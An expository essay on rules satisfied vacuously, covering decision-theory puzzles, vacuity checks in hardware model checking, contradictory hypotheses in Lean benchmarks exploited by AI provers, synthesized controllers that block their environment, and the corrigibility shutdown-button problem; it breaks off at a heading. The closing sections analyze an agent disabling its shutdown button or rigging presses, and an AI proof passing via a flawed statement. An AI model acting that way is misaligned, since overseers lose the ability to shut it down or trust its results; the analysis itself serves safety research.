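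Before the prediction, the case for Left is very strong. A policy of taking Right always costs $100, while a policy of taking Left leads to death with probability 10⁻²⁴, so Right is the better policy only if dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. An agent disposed to take Left can find the bomb only because the predictor sometimes errs. If she were perfect, such an agent would never find it, and a claim about what happens to the agent afterwards would be vacuous.

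*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that the agent knows it will burn. The predictor's simulation of the agent faces the same choice, so the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, choosing Left keeps the real box empty. This reply helps only if the predictor uses a simulation that the agent could mistake itself for. The predictor might use a cruder method that is still accurate, and then a defender of the reply has to claim that any sufficiently accurate model of a person is conscious.

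Another reply starts from a commenter's observation that the agent has at least three possible inputs: no note, a note predicting Left and a note predicting Right. With two possible acts for each, there are eight policies. If the predictor simulated the agent without a note, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note reports a bomb. That policy leads the predictor to leave Left empty and loses only $100 if she errs. FDT therefore recommends taking Left and burning only if the simulation also read a note predicting Right, which the predictor must have written before making her prediction. MacAskill's description doesn't specify this, but he could add it, and the conflict would return.

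*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping FDT's recommendations but explaining them as something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. This clarifies the disagreement. Both sides can agree that committing to Left before the prediction is worthwhile, but disagree about whether someone who made no commitment has a reason to act as if they had.

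MacAskill also argues that most predictors wouldn't test the agent's program. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both, a predictor can beat chance by knowing only where someone comes from. On the natural reading, an FDT agent then ignores the correlation and takes both boxes. Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders could accept this result. MacAskill thinks doing so gives up much of the reason for FDT, since the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

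### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor, is meant for agents whose hypotheses can't cover everything. A hypothesis can be a set of environments, such as all those in which every odd-numbered bit is 0 and the other bits can be anything. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. It can therefore allow for an observation, such as an amber signal, without giving it a probability. But if it sees a 1 in an odd-numbered place, it has the same problem as any other agent that observes something its hypothesis excludes.

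The environments in such a set respond to what the agent does, not to its policy, so they can't directly include a predictor who reads the policy. The Nirvana trick gets around this by including one environment for each possible prediction and giving infinite utility to any history in which the agent contradicts the prediction. *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* applies the trick to Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, using prizes of $1 and $100:

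| Policy | Predictor expected one | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | 100 | ∞ | 100 |
| Take both | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

A finite payoff is always worse than an infinite one, so the worst case for each choice is an environment where the prediction is correct, and the agent takes one box. Without the trick, the two infinite payoffs would be 0 for taking one box and 101 for taking both. The worst cases would then be 0 for one box and 1 for both, so the agent would take both.

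Critics ask why impossible cases should be added with infinite payoffs instead of deleted, and suspect that this method only reproduces the answer its designer built in. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* offers a less artificial version. It measures outcomes by losses between 0 and 1, and treats a contradiction as probability that disappears from the model. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradictory history counts as having zero loss. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore ignores that history in the opaque-box problem, without infinite utility.

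Both versions depend on worst-case reasoning. An agent that averaged over the environments would rate any policy that had some chance of contradicting a prediction as infinitely good. An agent that planned for the best case would need the reverse rule, which treats contradictions as infinitely bad.

The trick also works only if every policy is consistent with at least one environment. If the boxes are transparent and the predictor predicts the actual choice, the defiant policy contradicts the prediction in both environments. Its worst-case value is therefore infinite, and the agent chooses it. This is again equivalent to the convention that inf ∅ = +∞, because removing the contradictory histories leaves the defiant policy with no outcomes.

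A subtler failure occurs when the predictor tests the response to a full box. With the same prizes of $1 and $100, the trick gives:

| If empty, takes | If full, takes | Worst case with the trick | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 0 | 100 |
| both | one | 1 | 100 |
| one | both | 0 | 0 |
| both | both | 1 | 1 |

In one of the environments, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes whatever it sees, and so leaves the big box empty. An agent following the policy in the second row then takes both, as predicted. It would contradict the prediction only if it saw a full box, so it gets $1 instead of infinite utility. Under the trick, this policy therefore scores no higher than taking both boxes every time, although the policy actually earns $100.

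To exclude such cases, infra-Bayesians require pseudocausality. Roughly, the environment must not depend on what a policy would do in a situation that has probability zero under that policy. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes violates this condition when a perfect predictor decides whether to fill a box by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it full.

The trick works again if the predictor has a small chance of filling the box by mistake, because the agent in the second row then has some chance of seeing a full box and contradicting the prediction. Any chance of infinite utility makes the expected utility infinite, so the worst case is again an environment where the prediction is right. In the version with missing probability, a contradiction is only as good as a loss of zero, so a small chance of contradiction matters less. The policies in the second and fourth rows still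 tie if the agent faces the boxes once. Over many rounds, the chances of contradiction accumulate, and the policy that takes one box when it sees a full box does better.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. They don't need the Nirvana trick, because they let the set of environments depend on the agent's policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains $10 or nothing and the other contains $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, the two choices are worth

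EU(one) = 10α

EU(both) = 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α

These are equal at α = 0.55, and the agent takes one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. However, the agent starts out knowing the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this experiment doesn't test whether it could learn that a predictor is reading its policy.

Aryal and colleagues also measured how much planning for the worst can reduce or increase regret, the expected shortfall from the best policy. Their agents repeatedly chose between two slot machines, and in "risky" worlds the better-paying machine occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that had given such worlds a prior of only 1% had a median regret of about 610 in the risky worlds, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was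 about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

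## Specifications that hold because their condition never arises

Suppose the delivery robot's designers require it to wait whenever the signal is amber. On a road where no signal is ever amber, the robot meets this requirement no matter how it is built. Engineers who check hardware designs encounter such cases so often that they have developed automatic tests for them. Mathematicians now use similar tests on statements that AI systems have translated into a formal language.

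### Model checking and antecedent failure

Model checking is an automatic way to find out whether every possible run of a design obeys a rule, including runs that go on forever. An engineer describes the design as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, and writes the rule in a temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. If a run breaks the rule, the program, called a model checker, outputs that run as a counterexample, which helps the engineer find the error. Otherwise, most checkers just report success.

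The standard example of a rule is that every request is eventually granted:

always (if request, then eventually grant)

A machine that never receives a request satisfies this rule vacuously, a problem that Beatty and Bryant named antecedent failure in 1994. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, point out that if the environment controls the requests and never sends one, the rule is true of any machine in that environment. Even a machine with no way of granting requests would pass. (A machine that controls its own requests can get the same result by preventing them.)

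An engineer can easily describe a machine that receives no requests by accident. Full designs are often too large to check, so engineers remove parts and add simplifying assumptions. Armoni, Fix and colleagues report in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* that vacuity tests at Intel were useful mostly when these simplifications had removed something important. In one Intel design, a wrong assumption about the environment fixed a signal at false, so a rule that depended on the signal passed.

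In a 1997 passage that Gurfinkel and Chechik quote, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa say that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when they first checked a new hardware design. They add that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% figure comes from the group's experience, not a formal survey, but it helped persuade other researchers to work on vacuous passes.

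### Testing whether each part of a rule matters

An engineer can guard against antecedent failure by also checking that a request can arrive. Armoni and colleagues describe such handwritten checks as the usual practice in industry at the time. The checks are easy to forget, and it's harder to know what to check when a rule has nested conditions.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi developed a general method from the work at IBM. A system satisfies a rule vacuously if it satisfies the rule and some part of the rule does not affect the result, meaning that the system would still satisfy the rule if any other formula replaced that part.

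A part of a specification has infinitely many possible replacements, but if the part appears only once, it's enough to test the replacement that makes the specification hardest to satisfy. The part's polarity determines which replacement that is. A part is positive if it is inside an even number of negations, and negative if it is inside an odd number. "If request, then eventually grant" is equivalent to "not request, or eventually grant", so "request" is negative and "eventually grant" is positive.

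If a system satisfies a rule, it still satisfies the rule when a positive part is made true in more cases. The hardest replacement for a positive part is therefore "false", and a system that passes with it would pass with any other replacement. For a negative part, the hardest replacement is "true".

The rule about requests gives two tests:

- Replacing "eventually grant" with "false" gives "always (if request, then false)", which means that no request ever arrives.
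- Replacing "request" with "true" gives "always eventually grant", which means that the machine never stops making grants, whether or not anyone asks.

If a machine satisfies the original rule and either of these, it satisfies the original rule vacuously. Here are three machines that all satisfy the original rule:

| Machine | No request ever arrives | Grants never stop | Vacuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
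| Receives no requests and makes no grants | true | false | yes |
| Receives requests, but makes a grant every minute regardless | false | true | yes |
| Makes one grant for each request, and requests may stop at any time | false | false | no |

The second machine is like a pedestrian crossing where the button does nothing and the lights change every minute, so a green light follows every press without being caused by it. The method therefore detects more than antecedent failure, since the condition does arise here.

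The tests are also useful when a design passes them. Suppose the model checker tests "no request ever arrives" on the third machine and finds it false. It then outputs a run in which a request arrives. The original rule holds in every run, so this run also contains the grant. Such a run is a witness, an example of the rule holding when its condition is met. The engineer can read it to see whether the machine grants the request in the intended way.

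If the rule is vacuous, the altered rule can show why. Armoni and colleagues recommend testing large parts of a rule as well as single signals, because the results for larger parts are easier to understand. In the Intel example, replacing one whole condition with "false" gave a short formula that made the mistake clear, while replacing a single signal inside that condition gave a longer one that was much harder to read.

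### Parts that appear more than once

The test with "true" and "false" can give the wrong result when a part appears more than once. An example is the rule "if the light is on now, it is on at the next step". Replacing "the light is on" with "true" in both places gives "if true, then true", and replacing it with "false" gives "if false, then false". Both always hold, so the rule would count as vacuous in every system that satisfies it. But the rule does exclude a light that is on now and off at the next step.

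"The light is on" appears first in a negative position and then in a positive one, so neither replacement is the hardest test. Armoni and colleagues instead let the replacement be true at some steps and false at others, and count the part as irrelevant only if the rule holds for every such pattern. The pattern "true now, false next" breaks the rule, so the part does affect whether the rule holds. A model checker can test all the patterns at once if the engineer adds a variable to the design that may take either value at each step.

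This change also fixes a problem with the original definition, which allows only replacements written as formulas about the design. Suppose a design consists of one light that is always on, and the rule is "always, if the light is on, it is on at the next step". Nothing in the design changes, so any formula about its present and future is either true at every step or false at every step. The rule therefore holds whichever formula replaces "the light is on", so it is vacuous under the original definition.

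If a second light that blinks is added, replacing "the light is on" with "the second light is on" breaks the rule. The rule is then no longer vacuous, although the second light has nothing to do with the first. Under the definition that Armoni and colleagues prefer, "the light is on" matters to the rule with or without the second light.

For logics that describe branching futures, Gurfinkel and Chechik show that even this definition can depend on irrelevant details of the design. They propose another definition. Testing it can take much more computation in general, but is no harder than ordinary model checking for many common rules.

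### Which vacuous passes matter

The IBM group found that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) cites later studies in which engineers did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. The definitions of vacuity had changed by then, which may explain part of the difference. If every part of a rule has to matter, a pass also counts as vacuous when the design does more than the rule requires, as with the crossing whose lights change every minute. The button there has no effect, but whether that is a fault depends on what the city wanted.

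Ben-David and colleagues therefore concentrate on a narrower kind of vacuity, which they call temporal antecedent failure. It extends the case of the missing request to conditions that unfold over several steps, such as a request followed by a cancellation. In their experience, such a failure always indicates a problem in the design, the environment or the rule. Their method also identifies the reason for the failure and adds very little to checking time.

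Testing every part thoroughly can be slow. In experiments by Armoni and colleagues, checking one rule about a processor took 611 seconds, and checking its altered versions took 16,132 seconds (about four and a half hours). None of the altered versions held. For another rule, 13 of the 22 altered versions held, which produced many warnings. Armoni and colleagues let the user decide which ones to ignore.

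Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, the documentation for a tool that verifies blockchain programs, takes a similar approach. It recommends starting with the basic checks, which include the one for vacuity, because the advanced set flags some correct rules.

Some rules are vacuous in every system that satisfies them. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, give the example of a specification with two clauses:

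always (if busy, then eventually grant)

always (if not busy, then eventually grant)

Together these mean "always eventually grant", so "busy" has no effect in any system. An engineer can discover this before designing anything, which is especially useful when a program will build the system directly from the specification, because there is no separate design to compare with the specification.

Fisman and colleagues prove that, if systems may have several starting states, any rule that is vacuous in every system that satisfies it has at least one part that doesn't matter in any of those systems. Suppose instead that each part matters in at least one system that satisfies the rule. Combine these systems into one that can start as any of them. The combined system also satisfies the rule, and every part matters in it, so it doesn't satisfy the rule vacuously.

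### Contradictory hypotheses in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but it can't check that the statement is the intended one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) studies this gap in problem sets researchers use to test AI provers.

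One example comes from CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns an infinite repeating word made of the letters a and b. Its shortest period is N letters, where N is greater than 2ⁿ and n is at least 1. The task is to prove that at least n finite words are "ubiquitous", meaning that adding either letter to either end gives a word that also appears in the infinite word.

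To express that N is the shortest period, an early Lean version assumed that no natural number smaller than N is a period. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and this makes the hypotheses contradictory:

1. N is greater than 2ⁿ, so it is greater than 0.
2. By the hypothesis, 0 is therefore not a period of the word.
3. But moving a word along by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so by Lean's definition 0 is a period.

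An AI model derived this contradiction and then concluded, by the principle of explosion, that there are at least n ubiquitous words. Its proof never uses the definition of a ubiquitous word. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement does follow from its hypotheses. CombiBench has since corrected the statement to say that no positive number smaller than N is a period.

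Another translation that Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss has a similar flaw. The original problem lists numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and makes the list circular by defining aₙ₊₁ to be a₁. The Lean version required the whole list, including aₙ₊₁, to increase and also required aₙ₊₁ to equal a₁, which is impossible for any list of two or more numbers.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems, counting duplicates. They found 398 defects that a computer can confirm. Half of these were axioms, which a prover could cite as if someone had proved them, so contradictory hypotheses are only part of the problem. Their check for vacuity tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses by routine arithmetic and simplification. It works before anyone has proved the theorem, but it misses contradictions that require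 more than these routine steps.

In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems translate the exercises of a graduate algebra textbook into Lean. Another AI model judged between 1.3% and 20.2% of the files to be vacuous, depending on the system. The paper's examples of vacuity include a theorem whose conclusion is "true", so the figures cover more than contradictory hypotheses. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts, and they use its ratings only to compare the systems.

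OpenAI's GPT-5, given one attempt per exercise, produced at least one statement that Lean accepted for 44.1% of the exercises. The coding agent Codex, which uses the same model but can read Lean's error messages and try again, did so for 95.5%. The judge rated 2.2% of GPT-5's files and 4.6% of Codex's as vacuous. Perhaps some retries removed an error by removing the content that caused it, but the difference could have other causes.

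### Swapping the goal

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a test for contradictory hypotheses in a theorem already proved in Lean. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement, about which nothing is assumed, and checks whether the same proof still compiles. An ordinary proof should fail, because it establishes one particular conclusion. A proof that still compiles does not depend on the conclusion, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses.

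The CombiBench proof would fail this test. Its last step derives the conclusion from a contradiction, and that step works for any conclusion.

Kupferman and Vardi's method does something similar with "eventually grant". In a theorem that says "if these hypotheses hold, then this conclusion holds", the conclusion occurs positively, so the hardest replacement to prove is "false". Hypotheses that imply an arbitrary statement also imply "false". Certora's tool uses the same idea to test rules about programs. It adds "assert false" to the end of a rule, and if the rule still passes, no input reaches that command.

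But a model checker determines whether the altered rule is true, while the Lean test determines only whether one proof still works. Suppose a theorem has contradictory hypotheses, but its proof uses only a consistent subset of them. Changing the conclusion then breaks the proof, so the test doesn't detect the contradiction.

Mei and Douglas developed the test while translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry covers the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, and lists its zeros in one quarter of the complex plane in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of the same zeros in order of increasing real part.

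The zeros cannot be listed in order of increasing real part, because their real parts get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. Whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part. The hypotheses are therefore contradictory, but the mistake is hard to see because "increasing real part" looks like a reasonable way to order complex numbers. An AI judge compared the Lean version with the original and found it faithful, as did every other method in the comparison except the vacuity check, which detected the error.

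Mei and Douglas combine this check with two others. In one, AI models compare the Lean statement with the original, both directly and after translating it back into English. The other calculates both sides of a formula at sample points to see whether they agree. They tested the combination on 471 statements, 289 of which were wrong, some of them deliberately:

| | Three checks together | GPT-5.5 as the only judge |
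|---|---|---|
| Statements accepted | 105 | 178 |
| Wrong statements among those accepted | 5 (4.8%) | 28 (15.7%) |
| Correct statements flagged, out of 182 | 82 (45.1%) | 32 (17.6%) |

The vacuity check accounts for only part of the improvement. A statement has to pass all three checks, and results on other collections suggest that the numerical one contributes a good deal. On a set of graduate-level problems, the numerical check flagged 76 statements with no false alarms, while the vacuity check flagged 23, of which 10 were false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to the vacuity check because those problems came without proofs, so Mei and Douglas couldn't swap the goals. They could only look for statements that Lean can prove in one trivial step, and some good statements can be proved that way.

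False alarms may matter more in practice than they did in this experiment, where most of the statements were wrong. If a library has 1,000 statements and 50 are wrong, then at the same rates the three checks would flag about 49 of the wrong statements and 430 of the correct ones, so about nine flags in ten would be false alarms. GPT-5.5 alone would flag about 45 wrong statements and 170 correct ones. Mei and Douglas consider the extra flags acceptable because AI agents can deal with the easy ones. That seems reasonable for a reference library, where other proofs may rely on an error for years, but less so for a quick first draft.

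### Vacuous statements and weak ones

A statement can also be too easy to prove without being vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the translation until the system found a trivial proof. Similarly, a 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem requires both a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but one Lean version leaves out the equality cases.

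The hypotheses of the Olympiad problem are consistent, and a proof of the inequality would not work for an arbitrary conclusion, so swapping the goal reveals nothing wrong. The repairs also differ, since a weak statement needs its missing content added, while contradictory hypotheses need to be corrected.

Hardware rules can be weak in the same way. A machine that receives requests and grants each one after a thousand years non-vacuously satisfies "every request is eventually granted". Engineers use coverage checks to find weak specifications. *Sanity checks in formal verification* (2006) explains that a vacuity check changes the specification, while a coverage check changes the system. If an engineer makes the machine ten times slower and it still passes, the specification doesn't limit how long a grant may take. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* says that, for ordinary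 software, most techniques for finding faults in specifications look only for vacuous proofs.

Lean statements have no separate system to change, so finding a weak one usually means comparing it with the original problem. AI models can help, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 92 problems for six kinds of error, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

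Some statements fall between the two kinds of fault because their hypotheses are satisfiable but too narrow. For example, a formula may hold for all real numbers while the Lean version covers only the positive ones. Each extra hypothesis narrows the theorem further, and a contradictory one leaves it covering no numbers. Mei and Douglas report that this narrowing is a common error and that their numerical check can miss it, because the formula is correct at every point the check samples. Swapping the goal doesn't reveal it either, since the theorem is still true of the positive numbers and its proof depends on the specific conclusion.

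## Agents that satisfy a rule by preventing its condition

A machine that never receives a request satisfies the rule "every request gets an answer". In the hardware designs of the previous section, this usually happened because an engineer had described the environment wrongly. A machine that can influence its environment may also cause it by preventing requests from arriving.

### A robot and a door

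Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller, a program that keeps responding to its surroundings, from a logical specification. The engineer writes assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must provide. A synthesis program then looks for a controller that makes this conditional true whatever the environment does:

if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold

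A specification is called realizable if some controller can satisfy it however the environment behaves. Engineers include assumptions about the environment in the specification because some tasks are impossible without them. For example, a robot can't deliver parcels through a door that never opens.

Suppose a robot must carry parcels through a door that swings out into the corridor. The robot doesn't operate the door, so the engineer assumes that the door keeps opening, meaning that it always opens again sooner or later. The specification is "if the door keeps opening, the robot keeps delivering parcels". Here are three possible robots:

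| Robot | Can the door keep opening? | Does the robot deliver parcels? | Does it meet the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits to one side and goes through when the door opens | yes | yes, if the door keeps opening | yes |
| Waits to one side and never goes through | yes | no | no |
| Parks against the door forever | no | no | yes |

The idle robot fails because the door may keep opening, but the robot that parks against the door passes because it makes the assumption false. The synthesis program has no criterion for choosing the first robot over this one.

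*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis programs regularly produce controllers that satisfy a rule by preventing its condition. In the paper's example, two robots share a small maze. The first must keep visiting two of the corners, and the specification assumes that the second keeps visiting the other two. Both have to pass through the same middle cells, so the first robot should wait for the second to go by. The synthesis tool slugs instead built a controller that waits until the second robot is in the upper half of the maze, then parks the first robot in the lower corner that the second must return to. Neither robot completes its rounds, but the controller is formally correct because the assumption about the second robot no longer holds.

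Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, found the same fault in a real machine. An early specification for their forklift included two assumptions:

- While the forklift is stopped, the reading of its station sensor does not change.
- If the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station.

The forklift sometimes drove forward at a station, detected that it was still there one step later, and stopped forever. Under the first assumption, a stopped forklift at a station stays there, so the second assumption could no longer hold and the forklift no longer had to deliver anything. Maoz and Ringert found the cause because their tool labels each step of a controller with its reason, and one possible reason is preventing an assumption from holding. That controller had 80 states, but the final ones had about 3,000, too many to inspect by hand.

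An assumption can also fail by accident. In one run, the forklift's sensor falsely detected a station, and the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading showed no station. This broke the assumption that readings don't change while the forklift is stopped, and the forklift stayed where it was. In another run, unsteady distance readings broke the assumption that the forklift meets at most two low obstacles between stations, and it drove on without stopping for obstacles. The specification permitted both behaviors because it required nothing once an assumption had failed.

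### What the rules of synthesis already forbid

A plain material conditional would also let the controller break its own guarantees first so that the assumptions fail later. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives an example with two signals. The environment must turn on signal q at least once every two rounds, but may do so only when the system's signal r is on. The system must not leave r off for two rounds in a row. If it does, the environment has to break one of its own rules, which makes the material conditional true.

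These tools use GR(1), a restricted language, because synthesis from it is fast. GR(1) rules out the trick with r because a controller must keep its safety guarantees, which specify what must never happen, for as long as the environment has kept its own safety assumptions.

The strict rule doesn't stop the robot at the door. "The door keeps opening" is a liveness assumption, which requires something to happen again and again. However long the door has stayed shut, it might still open later, so the assumption doesn't break at any particular moment. Delivering parcels is a liveness guarantee, which the strict rule doesn't protect.

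### Well-separated specifications

Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli proposed a test for this fault in 2010. They call an environment well-separated if the system can't force it to violate the assumptions made about it. The assumption that the door keeps opening fails this test, because the robot can hold the door shut.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use the synthesis program itself to test whether a controller can satisfy a rule by preventing its condition. The test removes every restriction on the controller, replaces its goal with an impossible one, and checks whether any controller can still satisfy the rule. For example, a controller can satisfy "if the door keeps opening, something impossible happens" only by stopping the door from opening. The test is similar to replacing the goal of a Lean theorem, except that it covers every possible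 controller rather than one finished proof.

A good tool also reports whether the controller can force a violation from the start or only from some later position, and finds a smallest set of assumptions responsible. In the forklift's case, the two assumptions above cause the problem only in combination.

An engineer can repair the robot's specification by weakening the assumption to "again and again, either the door opens or the robot is in front of it". A robot that parks against the door then makes the assumption true, so it violates the specification by not delivering parcels. The engineer can instead add a guarantee that the robot never stops in front of the door. This is a safety guarantee, so GR(1) enforces it even if the door never opens. But the test ignores the controller's guarantees, so it would still report the assumption about the door. A warning therefore means that the controller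 could make the assumptions false unless the rest of the specification prevents it, which the engineer has to check.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, tested 79 specifications and concluded that this fault is a common problem. Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 students who wrote 599 versions of 88 specifications over a semester, and list the fault among the main obstacles to using synthesis in practice. The students were new to formal methods, but the forklift specification by Maoz and Ringert, who had experience with them, had the same fault.

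Passing the test doesn't guarantee a useful controller. Conner and colleagues built controllers for tasks that included making coffee and flying a small drone. Some of their specifications assumed that an action which can fail will succeed if the robot keeps retrying it. With one version of this assumption, the synthesis program could produce a controller that met the specification but entered a cycle from which it could never reach the goal. They therefore check each finished controller for such cycles, and their software does not install a controller that has any.

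### Controllers that leave the condition open

Majumdar and colleagues leave the assumptions unchanged and require more of the controller. Their added requirement, non-conflictingness, is that after any finite sequence of events, the environment must still have some way to fulfill its liveness assumptions. The robot that parks against the door violates this requirement. With the requirement added, their program finds the sensible strategy for the maze, and its running time grows with problem size at the same rate as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

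An engineer can't get the same result by adding another line to the specification. Each line is true or false of a single run, and a run in which the door stays shut looks the same whether the robot held it shut or the door just happened not to open while the robot was parked there. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what else could have happened.

A non-conflicting controller leaves the environment some way to fulfill its assumptions, but this is a weak requirement. Suppose the robot blocks the door all day except for one minute at midnight. This robot is non-conflicting because the door could open every midnight, but if the door would only open at noon, the robot delivers nothing. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) constructs "kind" controllers, which don't prevent any assumption from holding,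 even when they could.

Cooperative synthesis first looks for a controller that meets a stronger requirement, ensuring both the assumptions and the guarantees. The robot can't make the door open, so no such controller exists, and the program falls back on one that delivers parcels if the door opens when needed.

Best-effort synthesis compares controllers by the environments in which they reach the goal, here delivering parcels. It rejects a controller if another succeeds in all the same environments and at least one more. Parking against the door never delivers the parcels, whatever the door does, while waiting to one side delivers them whenever the door keeps opening, so best-effort synthesis rejects parking. The improvement comes from scoring the goal instead of the conditional. Parking makes the conditional true in every environment, so no controller could do better by that measure.

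### The shutdown button

A shutdown button gives an agent the rule "if someone presses the button, shut down". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study how to write a utility function that makes an agent follow this rule in the way its designers intend. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The function should have five properties:

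1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. Any agents that it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The rule about the button covers only the first property, and an agent can satisfy it vacuously by making sure nobody ever presses the button.

Suppose uninterrupted work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0. The programmers will press the button with probability 1/2, and disabling it beforehand, so that nobody can press it, costs 1:

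EU(leave the button alone) = 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5

EU(disable it) = 10 − 1 = 9

The agent disables the button because it works out that it will achieve more if nobody interrupts it, which requires no desire to survive.

An obvious remedy is to reward shutdown. If the reward is too large, however, the agent will want to be shut down. Suppose that causing a press also costs 1:

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Cause a press |
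|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 8 and 12. If interfering lowered the agent's utility by 0.01 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between 9.98 and 10.02. An agent that wants the button pressed but can't reach it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

A fixed reward of 10 works only while normal work is worth 10. If luck raises the value of the work to 100, leaving the button alone is worth 55 and disabling it is worth 99.

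One could instead apply the requirement of Majumdar and colleagues here, so that the programmers must always have some way of pressing the button. That would forbid the agent from removing the button, but not from persuading the programmers not to press it, because they would still be able to press it.

### Making the agent indifferent

Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the reward for shutdown as circumstances change. *utility indifference* describes Armstrong's first formula as the earliest technical proposal for any part of the problem, though an unsuccessful one. Soares and colleagues analyze a variation. Let N be the utility of normal work and S a utility that rewards shutting down properly. The agent's utility is

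N, if nobody presses the button

S + f(a), if somebody does

where a is the agent's first action and f is a correction term:

f(a) = E(N | no press, a) − E(S | press, a)

The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected without a press, and the second removes what it expects to get from shutting down. In the example, leaving the button alone gives f = 10 − 0 = 10, so

EU(leave the button alone) = 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (0 + 10) = 10

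Disabling the button is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. If the work becomes worth 100, f also rises to 100. Leaving the button alone is then worth 100, and disabling it is worth 99.

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, because f depends only on the first action and can't affect which second action is best. They also prove that the agent won't give up any value merely to change the probability of a press. The value of a first action is always E(N | no press, a), so until the agent learns whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like one that pursues N and is certain that nobody will press it.

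That certainty causes the method's failures. An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, making the machines obey shutdown commands would lower its utility by 0.01, and S gives −1,000,000 if someone presses the button and the machines keep running. The agent skips the work, because f then rises to 10 + 1,000,000 and the total after a press is still 10. A larger penalty in S would not change this, because f would rise by the same amount. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids this failure but makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which leads them to take bad gambles.

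The agent may also arrange for a press when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives N = 10 on heads and N = 0 on tails. If the agent just watches, E(N | no press) is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E(N | no press) is 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm. Similarly, an agent with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket would value a device as highly as the prize itself if the device pressed the button whenever the ticket lost. If a device made a press certain, "no press" would have probability zero, and f would be undefined.

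Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory (EDT), which critics accuse of managing the news, and suggest that counterfactuals might help. If the agent calculated what N would have been had nobody pressed the button, the coin in that calculation would still land tails half the time and the arm would add nothing, so the value would stay at 5. But this approach requires a sound theory of counterfactuals.

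The neglect of the machinery seems harder to fix, because the fourth and fifth properties conflict. An agent that pursues only N until the button is pressed won't devote any resources to staying easy to shut down, while one that puts preserving its shutdown behavior above everything else might use all its resources to check it repeatedly. The designers have to decide how much the agent should devote to this, because the rule about the button doesn't specify an amount.

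### Later proposals

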